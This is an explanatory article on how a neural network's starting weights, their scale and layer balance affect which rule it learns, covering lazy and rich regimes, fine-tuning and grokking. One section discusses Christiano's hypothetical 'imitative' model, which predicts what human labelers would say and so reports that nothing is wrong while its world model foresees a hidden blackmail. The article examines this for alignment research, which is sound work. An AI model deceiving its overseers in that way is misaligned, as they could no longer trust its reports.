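# Can a neural network's starting weights be chosen so that it generalizes as intended?

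## Why the starting weights could matter when several rules fit the data

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units ("neurons"), and each weight sets how strongly one neuron's output affects another neuron. Training sets the weights. It starts from some set of weights, compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a collection of examples, and changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs come close to those answers. The starting weights are called the network's initialization.

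More than one rule usually fits the training data. Two networks can reach the same score on the same examples and still give different outputs for inputs the examples didn't cover. A network's starting weights help determine which rule it learns. This influence is mostly accidental, and the question is whether a designer could instead choose starting weights from which training leads to the intended rule.

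The usual training method is gradient descent. A loss function turns the gap between the network's output and the right answer into a single number, for instance the squared difference. For every weight, the algorithm works out the slope of the loss (how fast the loss rises when that weight rises) and takes a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. Stein and Raidl (2026) point out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that the slope for any one weight depends on the current values of potentially all the others. So a difference in the starting weights affects the first update, and through it the next. Training might still erase that difference, and in some problems it does.

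Several rules can fit the same training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify all of these pictures correctly: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to go by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. The same problem can arise with photographs. If most of the cows in the training set stand on grassland, a network can identify most of them by detecting grass, but that rule fails for a cow on a beach.

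Ordinary testing can't show which of the rival rules a network has learned, because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples and every rule passes. Only out-of-distribution inputs, a kind the training data did not contain, can separate the rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They warn that choices made for convenience, such as an initialization scheme picked because it makes training run smoothly, can determine how a model behaves in the real world without changing its test score.

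The general name for whatever breaks such ties is inductive bias: everything other than the data that influences which solution a learner finds. The network's architecture belongs to it, as do the loss function, the training algorithm and the starting weights. (Geirhos and colleagues count the training data too. It is easier to think about initialization with the data held fixed.)

### A model with two inputs

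A model with two weights shows the effect. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example, both inputs are 1 and the target is 2, so every pair of weights on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits the data.

If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to each weight is w₁ + w₂ − 2, because both inputs are 1. Gradient descent therefore always adds the same amount to both weights, and the difference between them never changes. If the weights start at (1, 0) and the learning rate is 0.25, the output is 1, which is 1 too low, so both weights go up by 0.25, to (1.25, 0.25). The output is now 0.5 too low, and the next step leads to (1.375, 0.375). The shortfall halves with every step, and the weights settle at (1.5, 0.5).

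| Start | End | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly, but their outputs differ on the input (1, 0). The training data provides no evidence about which model is right.

In each row, the end point is the fitting solution nearest to the start. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends this to any linear model with more weights than training examples and a loss, like squared error, that a finite prediction can bring to zero. If gradient descent drives the loss to zero, it ends at the fitting solution closest to where it began, because every update is a combination of the training inputs and the weights therefore move only in directions that those inputs span.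 The learning rate and the choice of examples for each step don't affect the end point.

*On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) shows that in this kind of problem, a suitable choice of starting weights makes gradient descent converge to any solution picked in advance. For example, if the output should depend only on the first input, the intended weights are (2, 0), and gradient descent will reach them from any start whose first weight exceeds the second by 2, such as (1, −1). So for this model the answer to the question is trivially yes, but the designer had to know which weights express the rule. That is easy with two labeled inputs, but nobody can write down the weights of a large image network that classifies by shape, and if someone could, there would be little need to train it.

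Real training also differs from the example in important ways, including weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero. At each step, the algorithm shrinks every weight by a small fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay strength. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.1 as the customary strength for large language models. In the two-input model, gradient descent alone doesn't change the difference between the weights, but weight decay shrinks it. With a learning rate of 0.25 and a strength of 0.1, the difference shrinks by 2.5% per step and halves in about 27 steps. All starting weights then end up at the same point, roughly (0.95, 0.95), which is short of (1, 1) because the pull never stops. This agrees with the proof in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) that, in linear networks,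 weight decay selects the smallest weights that solve the problem.

Something similar can happen in deep networks. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) compares runs that start from weights of different sizes. Under a well-tuned standard recipe, with weight decay and 200 passes over the data, the spread between those runs fell to zero. Small learning rates, weak regularization, large batches and greater depth all preserved the influence of the starting weights. Whether the starting weights matter therefore depends on the whole training procedure, and a result from one recipe may not carry over to another.

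Suppose instead that the two-input model has to answer yes or no, and the training example (1, 1) has the label "yes". The usual loss for such classification problems keeps falling as the model grows more confident but never reaches zero, so the weights grow without end. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the end point in regression depends on the start, whereas in classification with cleanly separable classes the start becomes unimportant in the limit. Training may have to run for a long time before that happens. From a start at (−3, 3), the model answers "no" on (1, 0) until it gives the training example a probability above 99.7%. If training stops before then, the starting weights still determine how the model generalizes.

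Most networks are not linear, but Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, found the nearest-solution behavior in a small network that squares the signal at each hidden neuron. A quantity that training leaves unchanged links the final weights to the random starting weights, much as the difference w₁ − w₂ does above. However, all the perfect solutions in their problem compute the same function, so the starting weights affected the final weights but not what the network does. Different final weights are therefore not enough to show that networks learned different rules, which requires comparing their outputs on new inputs.

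### Answering honestly and predicting the labeler

An example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano shows why this matters for AI safety. In it, a model receives video of the last few days and answers questions in plain language about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. To produce training data, people watch the later footage and write down the answers. At least two quite different models would reproduce those answers.

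An honest solution reports what it represents as true. It contains a model of the world and a way of translating from that model into ordinary language, and it answers by translating. An imitative solution predicts what the human labeler would say. Its model of the world is just as good and includes the labelers, so it answers by working out what they would write. (Christiano's own terms are the "intended" and the "instrumental" model.)

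The honest and imitative solutions give the same answer wherever the labeler is right. Suppose the world model predicts that somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow and hide it well enough to deceive anyone who watches the footage. If the question is about Alice, the honest solution's answer includes the blackmail, but the imitative solution's answer is that nothing is wrong, because the labeler would say so, even though its world model predicts the blackmail.

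The two-input model illustrates this in simplified form. Suppose the first input represents what is true and the second represents what the labeler believes, and the two are always equal in training. The weights (2, 0) follow the truth and (0, 2) follow the labeler, while training from (0, 0) leads to (1, 1), which gives both inputs equal weight. The blackmail example corresponds to the input (1, 0), because the blackmail is happening but the labeler doesn't believe it. For this input, the honest weights (2, 0) give 2 and the imitative weights (0, 2) give 0.

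If the training data also includes a single example in which someone has deceived the labeler, x = (0, 1) with a target of 2, then only the weights (0, 2) fit all the data, and gradient descent reaches them from any start. Christiano himself points out that a model that predicts the labelers' mistakes fits flawed data better than an honest one. Starting weights can determine which of two rules a model learns when both fit the data, but they can't preserve a rule that the labels contradict if training runs until the model fits every label.

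The cartoon makes the designer's task easier in one way, by giving the network the truth as an input. A real network has to compute the truth from the video and then somehow connect it to words. Christiano also grants that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, though the meaning is clear enough in simple cases like Alice's.

The intended rule is the one the designer wanted. Geirhos and colleagues say the choice is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". It need not be the simplest rule that fits the data. If "simple" means small weights, the simplest solution in the cartoon is (1, 1), which is neither honest nor imitative. The network told stars from moons by position, whereas people go by shape. An initialization that favors simple rules would help a designer whose intended rule is simple but hurt one whose rule is not, and Christiano suspects that imitation may be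 the simpler of his two solutions.

### Three things that go by the name "initialization"

Researchers use the word for at least three things, and evidence about one of them may say little about the others.

Designers usually draw the starting weights at random from a distribution they choose. The distribution's spread sets the initialization scale, which is the typical size of the starting weights. In a network with several layers, designers can also adjust the layer balance, which is how large one layer's weights are relative to another's. Stein and Raidl argue that the choice of distribution matters more than the exact values drawn. They cite experiments by Glorot and Bengio in which changing only the distribution's parameters shifted test error by up to 12%, and one by He and colleagues in which a network converged from one distribution but not from another. Those experiments tested whether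 a network trains and how well it scores, not which rule it learns when several fit the data equally well. Stein and Raidl add that there are very few principled guidelines for choosing a distribution to get a desired learning behavior.

In the two-input model, the scale of the starting weights determines how much their other properties affect the result. Training from (0.01, 0) ends at (1.005, 0.995), almost the same result as starting from zero. From (10, 0), it ends at (6, −4), and the output on (1, 0) is 6. Balance between layers doesn't apply to this model because it has only one layer. In deeper networks, scale and balance also affect whether training leaves the network's internal features almost fixed (the lazy regime) or reshapes them to suit the task (the rich regime).

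The particular random draw can also matter. The starting weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) could come from the same distribution, with the same scale, yet they lead to models that disagree. In practice, a number called the seed fixes the draw, often along with other random choices such as the order of the examples. A designer can't control the result of a random draw, and can at most make several draws, train a model from each, and compare the resulting models.

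The remaining sense applies to language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build these models in stages. Pretraining on a very large and varied body of data produces a base model, which further training then refines. Fine-tuning is further training of this kind on a narrower set of examples. It starts from the pretrained weights, so those weights are its initialization.

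Such a start can hold information from earlier training, unlike a random one. Suppose the two-input model starts with weights (0, 0) and first trains on the input (1, 0) with a target of 2. Its weights end at (2, 0). If it is then fine-tuned on (1, 1) with a target of 2, the loss is already zero, so the weights don't change. The model keeps following the first input, although the fine-tuning data gave no reason to prefer it.

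Han and colleagues showed that a language model's loss at the end of pretraining does not fully predict how good a starting point its weights are for fine-tuning. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different strengths of weight decay and then fine-tuned them on the same tasks. In some settings, the model with the worse pretraining loss did better after fine-tuning. They measured how well the models learned the new tasks but did not test which of several rival rules a model would adopt.

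Whether this third kind of choice is a choice of weights is partly a matter of definition. A developer who changes the pretraining data chooses the starting weights for fine-tuning only indirectly, and the influence of that data then counts as inductive bias during fine-tuning.

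## Theory: how the size and balance of starting weights select a solution

In the two-input model, each weight affects the output separately, and gradient descent ends at the solution that fits the data and is nearest to the starting weights. A network with several layers multiplies weights from one layer by weights from the next, so the same data can lead to a different solution if the starting weights are small. The nearest-solution rule still holds almost exactly if they are large. Researchers have solved a few simple networks completely and can calculate which solution each set of starting weights leads to.

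### Large starting weights keep the features fixed

Let f(w, x) be the output of a network with weights w on the input x, and let w₀ be its starting weights. As long as the weights stay close to w₀, the output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + (w − w₀) · φ(x)

Here φ(x) lists the slope of the output with respect to each weight, measured at the start. The approximation replaces the output function with its tangent, which is linear in the weights. If the approximation holds throughout training, the network behaves like a linear model with the fixed features φ(x) as inputs, and with squared error the nearest-solution rule applies. This is the lazy regime. Some researchers call it the kernel regime, after the "tangent kernel" φ(x) · φ(x′), which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x.

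Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) recount in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* how researchers connected the lazy regime with the scale of the starting weights. Early work, including that of Arthur Jacot and colleagues in 2018, found the regime in networks with very many neurons per layer. In 2019, Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed that, under some technical conditions, a network of any width enters the regime if its starting weights are large enough.

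A tiny network with one input x and output (p² − m²)x shows why. Both weights, p and m, start at α, so the output starts at zero for any α. The network's features are the slopes of the output with respect to the two weights, 2px and −2mx, so they stay nearly fixed as long as p and m change by only a small percentage. Suppose the data require p² − m² = 1. If α = 10, training raises p to about 10.025 and lowers m to about 9.975, a change of 0.25%. If α = 0.1, training raises p to about 1, ten times its starting value, and lowers m to about 0.01. The features then change substantially, which puts the network in the rich regime.

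Deeper networks work the same way. Larger starting weights make the output more sensitive to each weight, so a smaller change is enough to fit the data, both in absolute terms and as a fraction of the weight.

Width has a similar effect, because when a network has many neurons, each needs to change only a little to fit the data. Woodworth and colleagues showed this with a two-layer linear network that had to complete a 10-by-10 table from 60 known entries. Each entry was the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The network recovered the missing entries when its starting weights were small, but when they were large, it fit the known entries and left the others at whatever values the random start had given them. Which outcome occurred depended on the number of hidden units as well as the size of the weights, so a very wide network can be lazy even if each of its weights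 is small.

In the lazy regime, the starting weights have a lot of influence because they and the architecture together determine the features. But the network can't learn features it didn't have at the start.

### A network whose solution depends on the starting scale

Woodworth and colleagues extended the tiny network to any number of inputs. Each input has its own pair of weights, pᵢ and mᵢ, and the output is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where bᵢ = pᵢ² − mᵢ². Each square represents two layers, as the product of a weight leading into a hidden unit and an equal weight leading out. In this design, called a diagonal linear network, each hidden unit connects to a single input. The network can represent the same functions as an ordinary linear model, but gradient descent adjusts p and m rather than adjusting b directly.

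All the weights again start at α. The slope of the loss with respect to pᵢ is proportional to pᵢ itself, so training changes pᵢ by percentages, and it changes mᵢ by the opposite percentages. With very small steps this gives

pᵢ = α·e^(gᵢ) and mᵢ = α·e^(−gᵢ), so bᵢ = 2α²·sinh(2gᵢ)

The exponent gᵢ is a weighted sum of the values that input i takes in the training examples, with the same weighting for every input. The function sinh is nearly linear near zero and grows exponentially farther out. If α is large, tiny exponents are enough to fit the data, and the bᵢ are proportional to the gᵢ, as in an ordinary linear model that starts from zero. If α is small, the exponents must be large, and an input whose exponent is somewhat larger than the others gets almost all the weight.

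Woodworth and colleagues turned this into an exact statement about where training ends. If gradient descent with very small steps drives the squared error to zero, it ends at the fitting solution with the smallest value of

Q(b) = α² · Σ q(bᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

The slope of Q with respect to bᵢ is arcsinh(bᵢ/2α²), which equals 2gᵢ. At the fitting solution with the smallest Q, the vector of these slopes must be a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the vector of 2gᵢ values is such a sum.

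The two extremes follow from the shape of q. For z near zero, q(z) is about z²/4, so for large α the penalty is roughly proportional to the sum of the squares of the bᵢ. For large z, q(z) is about |z|·log|z|. As α shrinks toward zero, the term log(1/α²) outweighs the rest of the logarithm, and the penalty becomes proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the bᵢ. Minimizing that sum tends to produce sparse solutions, in which most of the bᵢ are zero.

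Take two inputs and one training example, x = (2, 1) with a target of 2. Every solution with 2b₁ + b₂ = 2 fits. The smallest sum of squares is at (0.8, 0.4) and the smallest sum of absolute values is at (1, 0). Between these extremes, the formula gives the following end points:

| Starting weights α | End (b₁, b₂) | Output on (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.40 |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.39) | 0.39 |
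| 0.5 | (0.83, 0.34) | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | (0.95, 0.10) | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | (1.00, 0.01) | 0.01 |

All five networks output zero for every input before training and fit the example perfectly after it. They differ only in the size of starting weights that cancel each other out, yet after training their outputs on (0, 1) range from 0.4 to almost zero.

Which of them generalizes correctly depends on the true rule. If the rule is x₁, the rich solution (1, 0) is correct. If it is 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂, the lazy solution is correct, and a small starting scale makes generalization worse. If it is 2x₂, the true weights are (0, 2) and the correct output on (0, 1) is 2, but the network outputs at most 0.4 there for any α. Changing the starting scale moves the trained weights along only a short segment of the line of fitting solutions, and the intended rule may lie outside that segment.

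A designer can reach other parts of the line by giving the inputs different starting weights. If α is large and the second input's weights start four times as large as the first's, training ends at (0.2, 1.6). If they start ten times as large, it ends at about (0.04, 1.92). Woodworth and colleagues call these proportions the shape of the initialization and proved that shape affects the solution in the lazy regime but not in the rich limit. For any fixed proportions, the solution approaches (1, 0) as all the starting weights shrink toward zero. The effect of shape can fade slowly, though, and with a factor of ten and α = 0.01, the solution is still about (0.61, 0.78).

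The theory therefore implies a tradeoff in choosing a rule through the starting weights. Large weights give the designer detailed control over the solution, but the network's features stay fixed. The features can change if the weights are small, but then the details of the starting weights lose their influence, and a single general bias, toward sparse solutions in this network, determines the solution.

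That preference helps when it matches the task. Woodworth and colleagues studied problems where only a few of many inputs affect the target. In the rich limit, the number of examples needed grows with the number of relevant inputs times the logarithm of the total number of inputs. In the lazy regime, it grows in proportion to the total number of inputs, so the network can fit all its examples and still generalize badly.

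Getting close to the rich limit can require extremely small starting weights. In the worked case, α = 0.01 is enough to bring b₂ down to 1% of b₁, because the first input is twice as large as the second. If the training inputs were (1.1, 1) with a target of 1.1, the sparse solution would still be (1, 0), but getting equally close to it would require an α of about 10⁻¹¹. Starting that close to zero is impractical because the slopes are so small that training barely changes the weights. Woodworth and colleagues found that with three or more layers, the two limits stay the same but moderately small weights are enough to approach the rich one.

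At very large and very small α, training ends at the fitting solution whose p and m lie closest to their starting values, but they also proved that this does not hold in between. The rule that training finds the nearest solution is exact for linear models but only a rough guide for this network.

In experiments, they found a similar transition in networks with nonlinear units. They trained two-layer networks with 10,000 ReLU neurons (which output zero when their total input is negative and pass positive values unchanged) to fit a handful of points with a single input. Small starting weights gave functions that joined the points with straight lines, whatever the balance between the layers. Large starting weights gave smooth curves whose shape between the points depended on that balance. All these functions agree on the training points, so the starting weights determined what the nonlinear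 networks did elsewhere.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Woodworth and colleagues multiplied a common initialization by α. Every network reached 100% training accuracy. Test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more, close to the 2.7% of a network whose hidden features they kept exactly fixed by training only the output layer. The unscaled initialization, α = 1, lay just outside the lazy regime. The rich regime did better here, but the test digits were of the same kind as the training digits.

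### In classification, the stopping point matters as much as the scale

The results above assume a squared error that training can bring to zero. In classification, as in the yes-or-no version of the two-input model, the starting weights lose their influence only after long training. For the diagonal network, Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) show in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* that unlimited training leads to the rich regime from any finite starting scale, but that at any fixed training loss, a large enough starting scale keeps the network lazy. The boundary between the two regimes lies where the logarithm of 1/loss is roughly proportional to the starting scale α raised to the number of layers.

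The worked case illustrates this if we treat (2, 1) as an example of the class "yes". The ratio b₂/b₁ alone determines where the model draws the line between the classes. It is 0.5 for the lazy solution and 0 for the rich one. Suppose the loss is exponential, which behaves like the usual classification loss once the model is confident. If the weights start at 1, the ratio is still 0.46 when the loss has fallen to 0.01, and it reaches 0.1 only at a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁹. If the weights start at 0.1, the ratio reaches 0.1 at a loss of 0.13, near the start of training.

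Moroshko and colleagues report equally extreme numbers for a problem with three training points. The two-layer network had to reach a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ to leave the lazy regime when it started from α = 100, and about 10⁻⁴³⁴ to get close to the rich limit when it started from α = 1. Nobody trains to losses that low, so the theorem that the starting scale doesn't matter in the end, though correct, has little bearing on networks that stop at ordinary losses. At ordinary scales and losses, these networks matched neither limit. Even unlimited training did not always remove the starting scale's influence. In one example, several solutions tied for the smallest sum of absolute values, and the starting scale affected which one the network approached.

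Weight decay can move the diagonal network toward the rich solution much sooner. It penalizes pᵢ² + mᵢ², which for a given bᵢ is smallest when one of the two weights is zero, where it equals |bᵢ|. Long training with weak weight decay therefore leads close to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, whatever the starting scale. Some researchers explain grokking, a sharp rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy is nearly perfect, as a similar late shift from the lazy to the rich regime.

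### Layer balance

The diagonal network above has equal weights in its two layers. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) removes this restriction. If the first-layer weights start at u and the second-layer weights at v, the penalty has the same form, with u² + v² in place of 2α².

Two starts can therefore have the same product uv, and so the same overall scale from input to output, but lead to different solutions. In the worked case, u = v = 0.1 leads to (0.95, 0.10). With u = 0.01 and v = 1, the product is still 0.01, but training ends at (0.81, 0.38), close to the lazy solution. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps u² − v² constant, so the smaller weight changes more while the larger one stays almost fixed. This makes the model nearly linear in the weights that move. Azulay and colleagues simulated a problem with 1,000 inputs, five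 of them relevant, and 100 training examples. As they increased the imbalance, the network ended up closer to the lazy solution and its high test error, even when the overall scale was very small.

They also found that small starting weights do not favor sparse solutions in every network. In a fully connected linear network, where each hidden unit receives all the inputs, they proved that vanishingly small starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squares. In the worked case that is (0.8, 0.4), which the diagonal network reaches from large weights. The features do change during training, so this is not the lazy regime, but the network reaches the same solution as it would if they stayed fixed. The solutions that small starting weights favor depend on the architecture, so a designer can't assume that they will be rules with few features.

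Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) point out in *Get rich quick* that it also matters which layer has the larger weights. The slope for a weight in one layer is proportional to the weights in the other, so the layer with the smaller weights learns faster. They call a start "upstream" if the early layers learn faster and "downstream" if the later ones do.

The simplest case is a linear network with one hidden neuron, which computes a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). In a downstream start, the incoming weights w might begin at (0, 100) and the outgoing weight a near zero. On the example (2, 1) with a target of 2, training adjusts a until 100a is about 2 and hardly changes w, so the product aw ends near (0, 2). If w starts at (100, 0), aw ends near (1, 0). A large first layer keeps its starting direction, and Kunin and colleagues derived an exact penalty that trades off preserving this direction against keeping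 the solution small. When the overall scale is very small, upstream and balanced starts both lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squares. As in the two-input model, a designer who knows which direction expresses the intended rule can select it through the starting weights.

Linear networks learn features quickly only when the layers are balanced. In networks with ReLU neurons, Kunin and colleagues found that an upstream start can make feature learning faster still. Each ReLU neuron is active for some inputs and inactive for others, and its incoming weights set the boundary between the two groups. When those weights are small, as in an upstream start, a slight change can rotate the boundary a lot, so the neurons quickly come to respond to different groups of inputs even though no weight has changed much. From a downstream start, the boundaries stay where they are, and training only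 changes how much each neuron contributes to the output.

Kunin and colleagues tested the idea in larger networks by shrinking the first layer's starting weights. In image networks, more first-layer filters came to resemble edge detectors. Networks also needed fewer examples to learn an artificial task with a hierarchical structure. In a small transformer (the architecture of today's language models), they shrank the starting weights of the embedding, the layer that turns each symbol into a list of numbers. This made grokking happen considerably earlier, although the embedding held less than 6% of the network's weights. These experiments measured how soon or how well a network learned an intended task. Faster feature learning could also help a network learn an unintended rule if that rule's features are easier to find.

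### How the balance before pretraining affects fine-tuning

In a single stage of training, the diagonal network's solution is the same whichever layer is larger, because u² + v² is symmetric. When a second stage follows, it matters which layer is larger. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) pretrain a diagonal network on one task and fine-tune it on another. Between the two stages, they keep the first layer, adjusted so that the output starts at zero again, and reset the second layer to a chosen size.

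Pretraining leaves large first-layer weights on the inputs it used and small ones on the rest. At the beginning of fine-tuning, each input therefore has its own starting scale. If S is the square of an input's first-layer weight at that point, then

S = c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²))

Here b is the weight that pretraining gave the input, and c is the overall starting scale before pretraining, the sum of the squares of the two layers' weights. λ is the difference between those squares, first layer minus second, divided by their sum. It runs from −1, where the second layer has all the weight, to 1, where the first layer does. If the second layer is reset to zero, S has the same role that 2α² had earlier.

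The effect can be strong in the worked case. Suppose c is 0.001 and the fine-tuning example is again (2, 1) with a target of 2. For λ = −0.99, the first-layer weights start about one fourteenth as large as the second-layer weights.

| Weights after pretraining | λ | End of fine-tuning (b₁, b₂) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pretraining | 0 | (0.99, 0.02) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0.02, 1.97) |
| (0, 1) | −0.99 | (0.46, 1.08) |
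| (1, 1) | 0 | (0.81, 0.38) |
| (1, 1) | −0.99 | (0.97, 0.07) |

Without pretraining, the network relies almost entirely on the first input. If pretraining used only the second input, the same fine-tuning example makes the network rely on the second input instead, and its output on (0, 1) is 1.97 rather than 0.02. All these networks output zero for every input when fine-tuning begins, so the difference can't be seen in their outputs at that point.

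In the formula, 1 + λ multiplies every S by the same factor, so with a smaller first layer, the inputs that pretraining used keep the same proportional advantage over the others. But all the weights are now small enough for fine-tuning to prefer sparse solutions. In the table, when pretraining used both inputs, balanced layers spread the rule over both, whereas a smaller first layer lets fine-tuning pick out one. The smaller first layer also weakens reuse, because when pretraining used only the second input, fine-tuning can now use the first one too.

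Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice of starting weights gives both the full preference for sparse solutions and the full dependence on pretraining. They distinguish four regimes and compare them on three kinds of task: those that need only new features, those that need exactly the features used in pretraining, and those that need a few of the pretraining features.

| Regime | Start that leads to it | Task on which it did best |
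| --- | --- | --- |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | First layer far smaller than the second, second layer reset near zero | Only new features |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Small overall scale, first layer larger than the second | The same features |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Large overall scale, or second layer reset to a large size | None of the three |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Small overall scale, balance between the first two cases | A few of the pretrained features |

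The error curves come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous in general, but simulations of the networks agreed with them. With very little pretraining data, the balance makes hardly any difference, because pretraining yields nothing reliable to reuse. With a moderate amount, smaller first-layer weights can help even if both tasks need the same features, since fine-tuning can then correct pretraining's errors.

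To test the theory on a realistic network, Anguita and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image dataset. They fine-tuned it on the other two classes and repeated this for 50 random splits. Shrinking the starting weights of all but the last part of the network improved accuracy after fine-tuning, though the ranking of individual scales was not always consistent. Increasing the overall scale of the weights reduced accuracy. Shrinking the output layer's weights before fine-tuning helped for intermediate numbers of examples. The advantage of smaller early-layer weights persisted with a different optimizer, a 60/40 split of the classes, and fine-tuning on pictures of house numbers.

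After fine-tuning, the features in the networks' last layer varied in fewer independent directions than before, and nearly all of those directions were already present after pretraining. This matches the theory's prediction that networks in the rich, pretraining-dependent regime keep some pretrained features and drop the rest.

Another check used a small transformer, pretrained on modular arithmetic (addition and multiplication in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock) and fine-tuned on related problems with nine different wrap-around points. Over 25 seeds, smaller starting weights in the embedding generally gave lower error. Neither check controlled how many features the two tasks shared, so they support the practical advice about early layers better than the detailed map of regimes. Both measured accuracy on the fine-tuning task, so they don't show whether the balance of starting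 weights would change which of two equally accurate rules a large network adopts.

### What the solvable models leave out

The diagonal network receives the candidate features as its inputs, and a sparse solution is one that uses few of them. A deep network builds its own features, so a rule that needs few features in one network may need many in another. The theory gives no way to predict which of two rules about images or language will be sparse for a particular network.

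It is also unclear how far such formulas extend. Azulay and colleagues derived one for a single "leaky" ReLU neuron, which passes on a fraction of negative values. But they cite a proof by Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir that, for a single ordinary ReLU neuron with squared error, no explicit function of the weights describes which solution gradient descent selects. Kunin and colleagues say the main limitation of their theory is extending it to deeper nonlinear networks.

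The derivations also assume that training takes very small steps, each computed on all the training data. Real training takes larger steps on random batches of examples, and Kunin and colleagues note that this breaks the conservation laws behind their results, such as the law that the difference between two layers' squared weights stays constant. Weight decay also breaks these laws. The fine-tuning theory assumes that developers reset the output layer after pretraining, but they often continue from all the pretrained weights.

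Finally, the researchers chose the true rules in these problems, and small starting weights so often generalize better because most of those rules are sparse.

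## Grokking: when large starting weights delay generalization

If grokking is a late shift from the lazy to the rich regime, large starting weights should delay that shift. Experiments on grokking therefore help determine whether large starting weights change the rule a network ends up learning or only delay when it learns it.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in arithmetic tables with missing entries. In addition modulo 5, for example, numbers wrap around after 4, so 3 + 4 = 2. A training set might contain 15 of the 25 sums:

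| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | ? | 0 | ? | 2 | ? |

The network receives each number as an abstract symbol, with no information about its size. It could fit the training data by memorizing the 15 answers or by learning to add, but only addition gives the right answers for the missing entries.

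In the best-known run, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved in the first 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become nearly perfect. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) reports the same pattern for addition modulo 97. The network had memorized its training set, 20% of the table, by step 1,000. Its accuracy on the remaining sums stayed near 20% for thousands of steps, then rose sharply and reached 99% at step 33,000.

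Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the division run. In their other runs, weight decay more than halved the data a network needed to generalize, compared with most other changes to training. Pulling the weights toward their starting values instead of toward zero also helped, but not quite as much.

### The weight-size explanation

The weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures the overall size of a network's weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained networks while holding the norm fixed at various values. Training loss was high at small norms and almost zero above a certain norm. Test loss was lowest near one particular norm, w_c, and rose above it. At large norms, a network could therefore fit its training data without generalizing.

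Liu and colleagues concluded that training from large starting weights quickly reaches a nearby memorizing solution. The slope of the loss is then almost zero, so weight decay is the main thing still moving the weights. It shrinks the norm by a steady percentage until the norm reaches w_c and the network generalizes. If the norm starts at w₀ and the decay strength is γ, this takes about

time = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

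where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay. Making the starting weights ten times larger adds 2.3/γ to it.

To test this, they changed the scale of the starting weights on several tasks. In the simplest task, a small network learned to reproduce the outputs of another network from 100 examples.

| Task | Starting scale (1 = standard) | Weight decay | Generalization |
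| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducing a network | 0.5 | None, weak or strong | Early |
| Reproducing a network | 2 | None | None within 100,000 steps |
| Reproducing a network | 2 | Weak | Late |
| Reproducing a network | 2 | Strong | Earlier |
| Rating film reviews | 1 | None | Early |
| Rating film reviews | 6 | Strong | Late |
| Predicting a property of molecules | 1 | None | Early |
| Predicting a property of molecules | 3 | None | Late |

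They also delayed generalization on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights and cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. With large training sets, the delay shrank or disappeared.

The network-reproduction runs support the explanation best because their delay was also inversely proportional to the weight decay. The film-review comparison is weaker evidence because its two runs differed in weight decay as well as scale. The molecule runs had no weight decay, so something else must have ended the delay. Liu and colleagues attribute this to some implicit regularization, a preference built into the training process.

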